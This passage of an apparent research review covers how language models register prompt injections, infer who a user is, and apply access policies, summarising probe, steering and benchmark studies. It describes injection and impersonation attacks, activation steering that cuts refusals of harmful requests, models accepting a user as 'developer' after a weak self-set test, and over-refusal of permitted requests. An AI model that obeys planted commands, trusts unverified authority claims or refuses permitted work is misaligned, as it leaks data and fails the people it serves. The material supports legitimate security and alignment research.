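| PIShield | Injected and clean prompts | Last token of the prompt | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |
| J-lens probe | Injected and clean prompts | Injected text and the start of the reply | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | Agent turns with and without a planted command | Last token before the reply | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |
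| Role probe | The same text in different role tags | Tokens of the untrusted text | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | Ordinary sentences and "ignore previous instruction" attacks | Links from the last token to earlier text | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |

PIShield and the J-lens probe were better at detecting failed attacks, and the other three were better at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that an obvious attack is easy both to recognise and to reject, whereas an agent that follows an attack has to draw on the attacker's text to form its reply. When each detector takes its reading cannot explain the difference, because PIShield and the exposure probe both use a token at the end of the prompt but fall in different groups.

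The successful and failed attacks were worded differently, however, so a detector could score one group higher because of its style. To obtain more successes, Gupta and Tembey had added a sentence to some failed attacks telling the model to treat the planted instruction as the controlling request. Attacks with this added sentence made up 234 of the 569 successes (41 per cent) on Gemma, but only 7 per cent on Qwen. Attention Tracker separated successful from failed attacks just as clearly on Qwen, so the added sentence cannot fully explain the split. A fairer test would compare successful and failed attacks with matched wording.

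Other experiments support the distinction between whether an injected command is present and whether it succeeds. According to Gupta and Tembey, Qin and colleagues built a probe that detected injected text perfectly but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on success scored 0.953. Dong and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-8B's activations indicated more clearly whether a command was present than whether the attack would eventually succeed.

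Gupta and Tembey trained the exposure probe on AgentDojo, then tested it on single messages in which the untrusted text followed the label "External content", so both the data and the format changed. The probe did worse there than in AgentDojo, with an overall AUROC of 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma. The drop shows that the probe is less general than its scores on unseen AgentDojo settings suggest, but not that the original signal was spurious.

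### How these probes fit with role confusion

Ye and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both tested gpt-oss-20b. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a user's words still registered mainly as the user's when placed inside tool tags. Dong and colleagues' exposure probe scored 0.977 on the same model. These results are compatible because the probes measured different things at different places in the text.

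Ye and colleagues trained their probes on neutral text in different tags and applied them to each token of the suspect passage. The exposure probe was trained on examples of attacks and applied to a token after the whole passage, where the activation can combine information about the command, the surrounding document and the user's task. A command could therefore resemble user text at its own tokens and still produce a recognisable signal at the later token. The mismatch between a user-like command and the document around it might even be the reason the command is detectable.

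To investigate what their probes pick up, Dong and colleagues inserted multiple-choice questions at the start of a model's reasoning and compared the probabilities the model gave to the answers with the probe's scores. For Qwen3-8B, the statement that best matched the probe's scores, out of 128 candidates, was that a tool output contained "a directive about how I should respond". "Prompt-injection risk is present" did not rank first for any model, and ranked 87th for Gemma-4-31B. These results are correlations, and they depend on which statements Dong and colleagues thought to include.

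Yu and colleagues' source-role result is harder to reconcile with role confusion, since it concerns instructions and data directly. The wording of the prompts explains much of the difference. In Yu and colleagues' prompts, the sentence that indicated the command's status was always accurate. "Summarize this note" came from the user, and the command after it really was data. Some of Ye and colleagues' attack templates made false statements of the same kind, and those raised userness. A model that accepts the prompt's description of a command's status, whether true or false, would produce both results.

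So Yu and colleagues' probe does not pass the fourth test, which requires a signal to stay correct when surface cues mislead. They removed misleading formatting, but no attacker wrote the sentence that introduced the command. Ye and colleagues found that role tags did not regain control over userness in deeper layers, so later processing does not seem to correct the mistake either.

### Three explanations for the gap

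The signal may reflect the presence of an instruction, or of something resembling an attack, rather than the instruction's lack of authority. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow the instructions in it. If an attacker puts a command in the same file, a signal for instructions would respond to both the landlord's instructions and the attacker's. Dong and colleagues' probe scored 0.965 on a mixture of two other benchmarks, one of which, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions in outside content. This suggests that the probe doesn't respond to every instruction, but a single score for the mixture isn't enough to confirm this. To test whether the signal reflects authority, researchers could keep the file identical and change only whether the user had authorised the agent to follow it.

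Alternatively, the signal may represent authority but not affect the model's choice of action. Yu and colleagues' role direction partly fits this account. It predicted which AgentDojo attacks would succeed, but editing it in the messaging environment made almost no difference. However, they edited only one token there, and the model may have kept the same information elsewhere. The direction they learned from instructions and data in artificial tool results did reduce attacks in that setting. A stronger test would remove the signal from every token in a model that usually resists attacks, such as GLM-5.2, where only 0.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. If attacks then succeeded more often, the model must have been using the signal.

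Dong and colleagues suspect that safer models connect the signal to their plans. In the three models with the lowest attack success, the statement that best matched the probe was about injected text influencing the model's own next response. The pattern is weakened by Qwen3.5-2B, which had no such match even though attacks on it succeeded only 3.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for Gemma-4-31B. But Qwen3.5-2B also completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak an agent to carry out the attacker's tasks.

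The remaining explanation is that the model uses the signal, but something else outweighs it, such as the command's resemblance to a user's request. This fits the turns in which Qwen3-8B mentioned the risk and carried on, because the information had at least reached its written reasoning. It also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that attack success rises gradually with userness. Neither observation is conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its action, and userness may only accompany whatever makes an attack persuasive.

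Steering could distinguish between the three explanations. Researchers would strengthen the exposure signal in small steps while leaving the text unchanged. If the model does not use the signal, attacks should succeed as often as before. If the model uses the signal but other cues outweigh it, attacks should gradually succeed less often, and stopping commands that sound more like the user should take stronger steering. If the signal responds to instructions in general, the agent should start ignoring the landlord's instructions along with the attacker's.

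## What models infer about the person asking

Even if an assistant always recognised its user's words as the user's, it would still not know who the user is. A model that reads "What is Ben's salary?" might represent the kind of person asking, such as a woman in her forties with a degree. It might instead represent a particular person, such as Ana, or the office the person holds, such as payroll officer. Most research on how models represent users concerns the kind of person, but the company's rule about salaries depends on the office they hold.

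A colleague in marketing may share Ana's age, education and way of writing, so a correct profile does not identify her. Recognising Ana does not show which job she holds either, because only the company's records connect a person to a job. If she moves to marketing on Monday, her profile stays the same, but she may have lost access to salary data. The man who takes over her old job gains that access, even if he is otherwise nothing like her.

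### Probes for age, gender, education and status

Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Garg calls the two sets of probes they used reading probes and control probes. They applied the reading probes after a prompt asking the model about the user, with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. They applied the control probes at the end of the user's message, with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy, and used them to steer the model's replies.

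GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat simulated the users, playing people with assigned attributes in 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. In October 2026, Garg trained a classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters from the same conversations, to get a baseline for how well the text alone predicts the attributes.

| Attribute | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
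| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The classifier did just as well when given only the user's turns, scoring 0.91 to 0.98, so the clues were in what the role-played users wrote. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. It had evidently learned, in part, how GPT-3.5 writes when it role-plays.

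The published scores therefore cannot establish that Llama has an internal model of its user. They don't show that it lacks one either, because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute, and even a model that represented the user very accurately could hardly have scored higher. A better test would use conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute. The steering is separate evidence that the model uses something in these activations, and Garg's re-analysis does not address it.

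### A compact user vector

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used about 58,000 texts instead of inventing users. A little under half were real conversations, and the rest were adversarial prompts. The researchers asked three models multiple-choice questions about the user behind each text, covering 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and whether the user's intent was benign. They used the models' own answers as labels, so the study measures what a model infers about a user, whether or not the inference is correct.

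The method compresses the activation *h* at the end of the conversation, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a user vector of 128:

v = Ah.

A second copy of the model then receives a question about the user without the conversation. Software adds the user vector to its activation *h*₂ through another learned map:

h₂′ = h₂ + Bv.

Training adjusts only A and B, until the second copy's answers resemble those the model gave with the conversation in its context. Anything the second copy gets right about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

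Linear probes on the user vector predicted the models' answers with 75 to 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 to 80 per cent for the full activation and about 40 per cent for random vectors. Holmov and colleagues did not compare the probes with a classifier given the wording, so we don't know how well the text alone would predict the answers.

Their steering results are more informative. To change a model's belief about an attribute such as gender, they shifted the activation along the difference between the average user vectors for men and women. In Llama-3.1-8B, these shifts flipped 78 per cent of the answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21 per cent for shifts computed from the full activations and 13 per cent for random shifts. The advantage was smaller in Qwen3-8B (51 per cent, compared with 38 and 27) and OLMo-3-7B (44 per cent, compared with 21 and 15). As a further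 control, they replaced only B with a random map. The learned map did better than the random one in 85 of 86 attribute changes for Llama, 62 for Qwen and 71 for OLMo.

However, an edit aimed at one attribute in Llama also flipped, on average, 37 per cent of the answers about the other twelve. The vector seems to hold something closer to an overall impression of the user than to 13 separate facts.

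Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on artificial prompts in which the user states an attribute, such as "I don't have much money", before an unrelated task. These probes had an AUROC of about 1.00 on similar prompts but only 0.65 or 0.66 on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues conclude that a stated attribute can produce a different representation from an inferred one. However, the probes could have been detecting particular phrases, which would explain at least part of the drop, because each attribute value had only four fixed phrasings and these appeared in both training and testing. Probes trained on natural conversations did transfer to the artificial prompts, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.92, which suggests that the two representations overlap. Either way, a probe trained on statements such as "I work in payroll" might be a poor test of whether a model represents a user as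 a payroll officer when nobody has said so.

### Inferred intent and refusal

Flipping answers about the user is close to what A and B were trained to do. It matters more whether the inferred profile affects what the model is willing to do for the user. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98 per cent of a set of harmful requests. When Holmov and colleagues shifted its belief about the user's intent from adversarial towards benign, leaving the requests unchanged, it refused 62 per cent. Random shifts of the same size lowered refusals to 87 per cent, as did shifting its belief about the user's gender. Roughly a third of the drop could therefore come from disturbing the activation in any direction.

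It is less certain that the edited direction represents intent. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and a friendly manner were nearly parallel, so the model may represent only a general impression of an agreeable user. The direction also does not clearly separate the user from the request. A prompt's position along it predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.94 on 390 prompts, but the prompts were the forbidden questions themselves. A model that represented only how dangerous a question sounded could produce the same result.

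An older study suggests that a model's judgement of the user affects its judgement of the request. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how the perceived character of a user affected refusals by Llama 2 13B chat. Users who described themselves as altruistic or law-abiding mostly got no more help than before, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model discounts such claims. Most unflattering self-descriptions made the model refuse more. Shifting the model's activations had a stronger effect than any description, and could either increase or decrease refusals. Some user profiles also led the model to interpret the same request more charitably.

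These results meet the third of the four tests for something like "seems well-meaning", which is different from having permission. A colleague who asks about Ben's salary because she thinks he is underpaid means well but has no right to the figure, while a payroll officer is entitled to it even if he is bad-tempered.

### Recognising a particular person

Some models respond to who the user is when they recognise the name. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *user awareness in frontier models*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Transluce. They worked mainly with Claude Code, a programming assistant that puts the user's account email address into the model's input. They created 280 user identities, each with an email address and a short memory file: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 members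 of the general public. When asked what it knew about the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71 per cent of the famous identities.

When the user was a famous AI researcher, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, even though the tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity. Invented people with the same employers as the researchers produced smaller drops, so both the name and the affiliation seem to matter.

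The effects for some individuals are much larger than the averages. Given the same borderline requests, Claude was suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads its character training at Anthropic, 7.3 points less often than of an ordinary user. It was suspicious of Emily Bender, the linguist behind the octopus argument, 14 points more often than of an ordinary user, and gave her substantive help 13 points less often.

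Zhong and colleagues wrote these people's names and addresses into the input themselves, so the model was responding to the name and not to the person. It also weighed the addresses differently from a security system. Askell's published address reduced suspicion by 11 points, but a constructed address at Anthropic's domain reduced it by only 3.3. Most of the published addresses in the study did not belong to the person's current employer. A plausible reason for the difference is that the published address appeared more often in the training text, which has no bearing on who is typing.

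### Claiming an office

The information a model gets about a user's role is usually the user's own claim, which a layperson can type as easily as a physician. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, gives a model the same false statement with different openings, from "I read online that" to "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that". Because only the opening changes, any difference in how often the model accepts the statement comes from the claimed role. In one version, the system message also contains the correct answer.

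The stated identity of the person asking can affect a model's answers even to factual questions, where the right answer is the same for everyone. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested two older Claude models on short factual questions with descriptions of the asker attached. Claude 3 Sonnet answered fewer questions correctly for people of high authority (8.4 per cent) than for people of low authority (10.4 per cent). Credulous askers got correct answers 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.7 per cent for sceptical ones. In 868 cases across the study, a model responded that it did not know the answer to a question it had answered when no description was attached. One model refused to answer a retiree's question about Parkinson's disease, apparently because it treated the question as a request for medical advice.

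Newer models seem better at rejecting unsupported claims of authority, but some can be persuaded to verify them with a weak test. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five assistants that the user had helped to develop them. All five rejected the claim. The user then asked each assistant to write ten questions that only a real developer could answer, and to judge the answers. The user answered using public documentation and general engineering knowledge.

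Claude declined to set the test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT set one but maintained that the test could only measure knowledge, and returned "Cannot verify". Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 both returned "Verified", and Qwen welcomed the user back to the team. Llama 3.2 also accepted the user as its developer. Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model, so the experiment shows that models can accept such a claim but not how often they do.

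In the salary example, an assistant might ask a colleague how payroll handles pension deductions, but anyone who has worked in accounts could answer. A correct answer is evidence of knowledge that many people who don't hold the role also have. Harder questions would not help, because the assistant has no record that links a good answer to a person.

The false verdict did not appear to give the user any new access. Replies from Qwen and Mistral stated this explicitly, but they are only self-reports of how the models would behave. Llama provided a more direct test. After it accepted the user as verified, its replies claimed access to its own hidden settings, but it still refused to reveal server addresses or passwords. Abbas and Xu are more concerned that software could save "role: developer, status: verified" to the assistant's memory and a later step could treat the note as fact, though they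 did not observe this.

### A profile as evidence of identity

An inferred profile is not worthless as evidence. Suppose that a probe for a "payroll" profile responds to 90 per cent of messages from payroll staff and 5 per cent of messages from everyone else. If half of all salary requests come from payroll, a request that triggers the probe comes from payroll with probability

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

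But if people learn that the assistant gives out salaries, and only one request in fifty then comes from payroll, the probability falls to 0.27. Impostors who imitate the way payroll officers write, as in the "deductions" example, would lower it further.

Recognising a particular writer would be stronger evidence, and Zhong and colleagues note that models can identify some authors from style alone. But recognising Ana's style would not show whether she holds the office today, or whether she wrote the message or someone pasted in her words.

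A profile makes more sense as a reason for doubt than as a reason to grant access, because a false alarm only delays Ana by a few seconds, while a false match discloses Ben's salary. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum post from November 2025, reports that when the user changed mid-conversation without any announcement, the age group indicated by the model's activations usually changed within one or two turns. Software that monitored this signal could ask for another login if Ana's teenage son sat down at her open session, but it would probably miss a colleague of Ana's age.

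Even this limited use would treat people unequally. If most of the payroll staff in the training data are women in their forties, a young man who has just joined payroll will keep failing the check, while a woman in her forties who works in marketing will pass it. A model also makes default assumptions when it has little information about a person. In the models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the average user vector corresponded to a European man with a middle income and benign intentions. They warn against using such vectors to make decisions about individuals.

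The new payroll officer might never find out why the assistant treats him differently. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude's reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in less than 1 per cent of trials, though for Sonnet they could see only a summary of the reasoning. A login, by contrast, gives him the same standing as everyone else in payroll, and if it fails, he can ask someone to correct the record.

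## Authorisation: whether a model can tell what a requester may do

A login can establish that the person typing is Ana and that she works in payroll, but not what payroll staff may do. The company has to decide that separately, and the assistant can apply the decision only if it appears in the model's input or was trained into its parameters.

### Permission as a relation

Nobody is authorised in general. Ana may read Ben's salary but not change it, and she may not see his medical records at all. Permission connects a person, an action and an object, usually under conditions such as a purpose or an end date. In 1971 the computer scientist Butler Lampson set this out as an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted actions in each cell. Part of the matrix for the salary example might look like this:

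| | Ben's salary | Ben's bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (payroll) | read | read, change |
| Colleague (marketing) | none | none |
| Auditor | read | none |
| Head of payroll | owner, read, change | owner, read, change |

Let A[*s*, *o*] be the set of actions in the row for person *s* and the column for object *o*. Then *s* may perform action *a* on *o* when *a* ∈ A[*s*, *o*] and any required conditions are met at that moment. An "owner" entry lets the head of payroll add or remove other people's entries in the same column, so the matrix also records who may change it.

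Large companies attach permissions to roles to avoid setting them separately for every person and object. Apache Casbin's *OrBAC*, a documentation page for an open-source access-control library, describes a system that also groups actions and objects, separately for each organisation. One company can therefore permit a combination of person, action and object that another forbids.

This makes permission harder to probe for than age or education. A probe that separates payroll staff from everyone else identifies a row of the matrix, but the assistant needs a single cell. A model that represents permission should distinguish Ana's request to read Ben's salary from her request to change it, even though the person and the object are the same.

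### Why a request cannot authorise itself

The philosopher John Searle used the term "status function" for a function that something can perform only because people accept that it has a certain status. A piece of paper counts as a banknote because a central bank issued it, so even a flawless forgery is not money. Institutional facts like this depend on rules that people recognise and on someone with the right standing applying them.

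Ana's permission is an institutional fact. She has it because someone with authority over salary data granted it, and she would still have it if her request were rude or didn't mention payroll.

Words can create permission if the right person writes them. When the head of payroll writes "Omar may see the salary file until Friday", the sentence itself gives Omar permission rather than reporting that he already has it. It would have no such effect if a colleague in marketing wrote it. A model therefore has to represent who wrote the sentence and whether that person had the power to grant access, as well as what the sentence means.

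A system's successful response doesn't prove permission either. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026), which describes a monitor for web applications, does not treat such a response as proof that the user had permission, because the application that responded may itself have the authorisation fault the monitor is meant to detect. Hardy's compiler successfully wrote to the billing file, although nobody had permitted the user to overwrite it.

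*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an agent should work out useful steps that the user didn't spell out, but "should not invent new authority". If Ana asks for a payroll summary, the agent can infer that it needs to open the salary file, but it should not infer that she wants the summary sent to the whole department.

### Understanding, applying, tracking and verifying

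"Can a model tell what someone may do?" could refer to any of four abilities.

- Understanding the concept: the model can explain, for instance, why a thief with Ana's password is not authorised.
- Applying a stated policy: given the rules and the requester's role, the model finds the person, action and object in the request and reaches the right decision.
- Tracking changes: the model keeps up with grants, delegation and withdrawal over time.
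- Verifying a claim: the model establishes that the requester really is the person to whom the policy gives access.

Sceptics tend to cite failures of verification, while benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can apply a policy. A model could apply policies very well and still be unable to verify anything, so evidence about one ability doesn't settle whether the model has the other.

### The argument from identical messages

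The argument against verification is that a model gives identical probabilities for identical inputs, however it works inside. If an authorised person and an unauthorised one send the same input, the model is therefore equally likely to disclose the information to either.

Suppose that 95 per cent of the people who send "What is Ben's salary?" are authorised, and that the model discloses the salary with probability *d*. It leaks the salary in 0.05*d* of all cases and wrongly refuses in 0.95(1 − *d*). If it always answers, it leaks the salary in 5 per cent of cases. To cut leaks to 1 per cent, it would have to answer only one request in five, and would wrongly refuse 76 per cent of all requests. Training can change *d*, but it can't reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

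Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of what the model could infer. If *m* is the message, the probability that its sender is authorised is

P(authorised | m) = 0.95 × P(m | authorised) / [0.95 × P(m | authorised) + 0.05 × P(m | unauthorised)].

If both kinds of sender would write the message equally often, the two likelihoods cancel and the estimate stays at 0.95, no matter how common the message is or how accurately the model represents its meaning. An estimate of 0.95 justifies an answer only if a leak is less than 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, because 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

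A claim to be authorised can count against the sender. If 1% of authorised people add "I have clearance for this" but 20% of impostors do, the claim lowers the estimated probability that the sender is authorised from 0.95 to 0.49.

The argument is sound, but a human clerk who sees only the typed note faces the same limit. In practice, the clerk might recognise a voice or ring Ana's extension. An agent may have similar options, such as looking up the staff directory or sending a code to Ana's phone. The result adds tokens to the sequence, so the two inputs are no longer identical.

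A reliable label removes the limit too. Suppose the software writes "authorised for salary data" into the input for everyone who has that permission and, by mistake, for one in a thousand of those who don't. When the label appears, the probability that the sender is authorised rises from 0.95 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.001), which is about 0.99995. This assumes the model can tell the label from a user's imitation of it, which the experiments on role tags give reason to doubt.

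So the argument shows a limit only on what a model can verify from the message alone. It leaves open whether a model that has a correct label and a written policy will use both to decide what the requester may do.

### Applying a policy written in the prompt

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested this with databases, where a program can work out the right decision exactly. They started from two collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles. One role could see everything, another only some of the tables, another all the tables but only some columns, and the last very little. The model received a question, the database's structure and the user's permissions, and had to write a database query in SQL or reply "Access Denied".

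A query *y* complies with the policy for user *u* if

tab(y) ⊆ Tᵤ, and col(y, t) ⊆ Cᵤ(t) for every table t in tab(y),

where tab and col are the tables and columns that the query uses, and Tᵤ and Cᵤ are those the user may see. The right decision is to permit the request if some compliant query would answer the question. For instance, a user who can see the table of students but not its email column may ask how many students there are, but not for their addresses.

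Klisura and colleagues scored refusals by F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision, P, is the share of refusals that were correct and recall, R, is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. They compared a direct decision with a two-step design, in which one model writes the query and another checks it against the policy. The table shows F1 for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Spider: direct | Spider: two steps | BIRD: direct | BIRD: two steps |
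|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

These scores overstate performance, because a program that refused everything would score 0.67 on a test in which half the requests are forbidden. When GPT-4o-mini made direct decisions on Spider, it let through 29 per cent of forbidden requests. The two-step design cut this to 14 per cent. On BIRD it let through 5 per cent, but more than a fifth of the requests it refused were permitted.

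The models were no better trained in one design than in the other, so better training doesn't explain the gain from checking. The email column, for example, appears in the SQL query for "How can I reach the top students?" but not in the question itself. Once the query exists, applying the policy mostly means comparing two lists of names. Many of the direct failures may therefore have happened because the models couldn't work out which objects a request involved, rather than because they didn't understand that some objects were forbidden.

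Decisions also became less accurate as policies got longer, which doesn't happen with a database's own permission check. On BIRD, F1 for GPT-4o-mini's direct decisions fell from 0.81 with short policies to 0.63 with long ones, and F1 for the two-step design fell from 0.90 to 0.69.

OrgAccess, a synthetic benchmark that Klisura and colleagues also draw on, covers a wider range of office rules. It has 40 kinds of permission, such as spending limits and restrictions by region, and models must choose between full access, partial access and rejection. Easy questions involve one permission, medium ones three and hard ones five. GPT-4.1's F1 for rejections was 0.74 on easy questions, 0.68 on medium ones and 0.27 on hard ones.

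The result on the hard set is difficult to interpret. If the three answers are about equally common, as intended, guessing would score about 0.33. A model that scores lower must deviate from the answer key systematically. The models may make consistent mistakes, but the key may also be wrong, because a language model wrote most of the questions and answers, and experts corrected about 750 of the explanations in the hard set. The decline from one permission to three is smaller but more believable.

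Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well the strongest current models apply a policy. A more recent paper, *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), still found failures in three models that could call other software. When nothing outside the model filtered the available tools, between 48.5 and 68.5 per cent of calls were unauthorised. The best prompt failed to block up to 37 per cent of adversarial attempts.

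### Training a policy into the model

A company could instead train the policy into the model's parameters. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, invented companies with 20 roles, in which managers inherit the permissions of the people below them. If S(*r*) is the set of requests assigned to role *r*, a person in that role may make any request in

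A(r) = ⋃ S(r′), over r itself and every role r′ below it.

The models had to learn this rule from about 6,000 examples, each with a role, a request and the right decision, because the prompt never stated it. The software added the role to each request, so the user couldn't remove it.

The best systems made the right decision about 90 per cent of the time. One of them, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that only granted or denied access, was right in 89.3 per cent of cases on one of the two datasets. It wrongly denied only 2 per cent of authorised requests, and it rejected 99.8 per cent of requests from roles that didn't exist in the company, which were easy to deny. But when a real employee asked for something that belonged to another role, as in the case of the marketing colleague, it wrongly granted the request 25.2 per cent of the time. Unlike requests from nonexistent roles, these require the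 model to relate the person to the object.

Job titles also worked better than numeric codes. When Almheiri and colleagues replaced a title such as "IT Department Manager" with a code such as "1.2", the models granted more unauthorised requests and denied more authorised ones. A likely reason is that a title lets the model use general knowledge about what the job involves. This stops helping when a company departs from the usual pattern, for example by giving only one of two auditors access to salaries.

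Almheiri and colleagues also began some requests with false claims, such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this". A smaller Llama model resisted these 70 per cent of the time, or 87 per cent after training on similar attempts. The input always included the true role, so the test measured which statement the model relied on.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained models to write out whether the user is authorised before answering. Each user, document and tool has a permission label in the input. The model first writes which permission the request needs, then which ones the user has, then whether they match, and only then answers or refuses. The training examples cover users with the right label, users with a wrong one, and members of the public with none.

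Li and colleagues tested an earlier method, SudoLM, on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Members of the public got restricted answers 4 to 18 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Users with a label for the wrong subject got restricted answers 79 to 100 per cent of the time, without any attack. SudoLM had evidently taught the models to check whether a user had any permission (in Lampson's terms, whether the user's row was empty), not whether the permission covered the question.

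With Chain-of-Authorization, users with the wrong label got restricted answers at most 0.27 per cent of the time, even when they used persuasive or disguised wording. But members of the public succeeded up to 9 per cent of the time against the smallest model. After this training, accuracy for authorised users on a broad knowledge test was 3 to 10 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

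This is the best evidence so far that a language model can apply a policy reliably, but the policy was simple. The model had to recognise that a question was about chemistry and compare that with the label "chemistry", with no conditions or exceptions. The label was always true, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could verify it.

Li and colleagues then changed parts of the written reasoning. When they inserted a false statement that the permissions didn't match, a model that had answered every authorised request refused every one, so the written decision controls the answer. Inserting "the permissions match" for a user with the wrong label would matter more for security. Ye and colleagues' success with forged reasoning suggests that an attacker would try this.

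### Clusters by permission

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of an internal state for permission. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same questions under different permissions, for HR, finance, legal, sales, and research and development, and recorded the activation at the last token in a middle layer of each model. They plotted the activations with t-SNE, which shows long vectors as points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. The points formed a separate group for each permission, although they describe the groups as "not strictly linearly separable".

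They then used the groups to control what the models disclosed. For each permission *p*, they took the average activation c_p as an anchor. When a user asks a question, software measures how far the activation is from the anchor for that user's permission. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the software refuses. In between, the software steers the activation towards the user's own anchor and away from the others:

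h′ = h + α(c_p − h) − β Σⱼ (cⱼ − h),

where *j* ranges over the permissions that the user doesn't have. They chose α = 0.6 and β = 0.02. To test the method, they had users pretend to hold another role. The table shows how often such attacks succeeded.

| Model | No policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt | Steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 27.8% | 10.1% |
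| Gemma-7B | 89.4% | 31.0% | 8.4% |

With no policy in the prompt, the impostor's claim was the model's only information about permission, so a success rate of 90 per cent isn't surprising. Adding the written policy removed about two thirds of the successes, and the steering method removed about two thirds of the rest. Zhang and colleagues assume that a login has already established the user's real permission. The software picks the anchor to match that permission, whatever the impostor types, so the further drop under steering doesn't mean that the models had become better at spotting impostors.

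It isn't clear that the steering was responsible, either. The method also refuses outright when an activation is far from the anchor, and that could have stopped many of the attacks. On ordinary questions, restricted terms appeared in the replies at a rate of 1.3 per cent both with α at 0.6 and with α at zero, when nothing pulled the activation towards the user's anchor. Zhang and colleagues don't give attack success rates for the same comparison.

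The design can't show that the clusters reflect more than the wording of the label. For any one question, the inputs differed only in the permission, so any difference in the model's activations must come from that. A classifier that checked for the word "finance" would sort the examples perfectly, so the text-only floor is already at its maximum and the clusters can't rise above it. The clusters would appear whether the model represented what the user may see or only that the input mentioned finance.

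Steering could also work through topic alone, because the permissions in this dataset closely follow departmental topics. Moving an activation nearer to the finance anchor might make the reply more about finance, and a reply about finance contains fewer terms restricted to HR.

Li and colleagues come closer to testing the difference with plots that compare questions with a matching label, a label for another subject, and the public label. In the original Llama-3.1-8B, the public examples formed their own group, but those with matching and mismatched labels overlapped heavily, as one would expect if the model registers the label without relating it to the question. Even after training, the overlap remained at the end of the prompt. The three groups separated only after the model had written its decision, when a classifier could have read the word "match" or "mismatch" in the text.

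However, overlap in a t-SNE plot is weak evidence that the information is missing, because t-SNE reduces thousands of numbers to two and can hide a difference that a linear probe would find. Li and colleagues also looked only at the last layer, while Zhang and colleagues found the clearest groups in the middle layers.

A better experiment would repeat the one with the swapped staff list, but change the rules instead of the departments. In half the inputs, a system message could state that group K may see salaries and group M may not, and in the other half the reverse. If a probe trained on some groups could separate permitted from forbidden requests for groups and rules outside its training data, it would have detected something more general than a label.

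### Grants that change

Real permissions change while people are using them, but the studies above mostly leave this out. Klisura and colleagues used fixed roles and note that temporary delegation could affect their results. Almheiri and colleagues didn't study roles that a company adds or changes after training. If a policy is stored in the model's parameters, a new rule could require retraining.

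Delegation makes it harder to tell what a requester may do. Suppose Ana goes on leave and lets Omar run the monthly salary report until Friday. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that permissions should narrow at each delegation, so that Omar can't receive more than Ana has, and an agent working for Omar can't receive more than he does. On Wednesday the company withdraws Ana's access. Whether Omar also loses his depends on the company's rules, and can't be worked out from Ana's message to him.

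Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, show what keeping track involves. Their software stores each grant, limit and fact as a separate item, with a version number and links to the items it depends on. A payment within a price limit is authorised only if

authorised = (up to date) × (within the limit) × (the limit itself is authorised),

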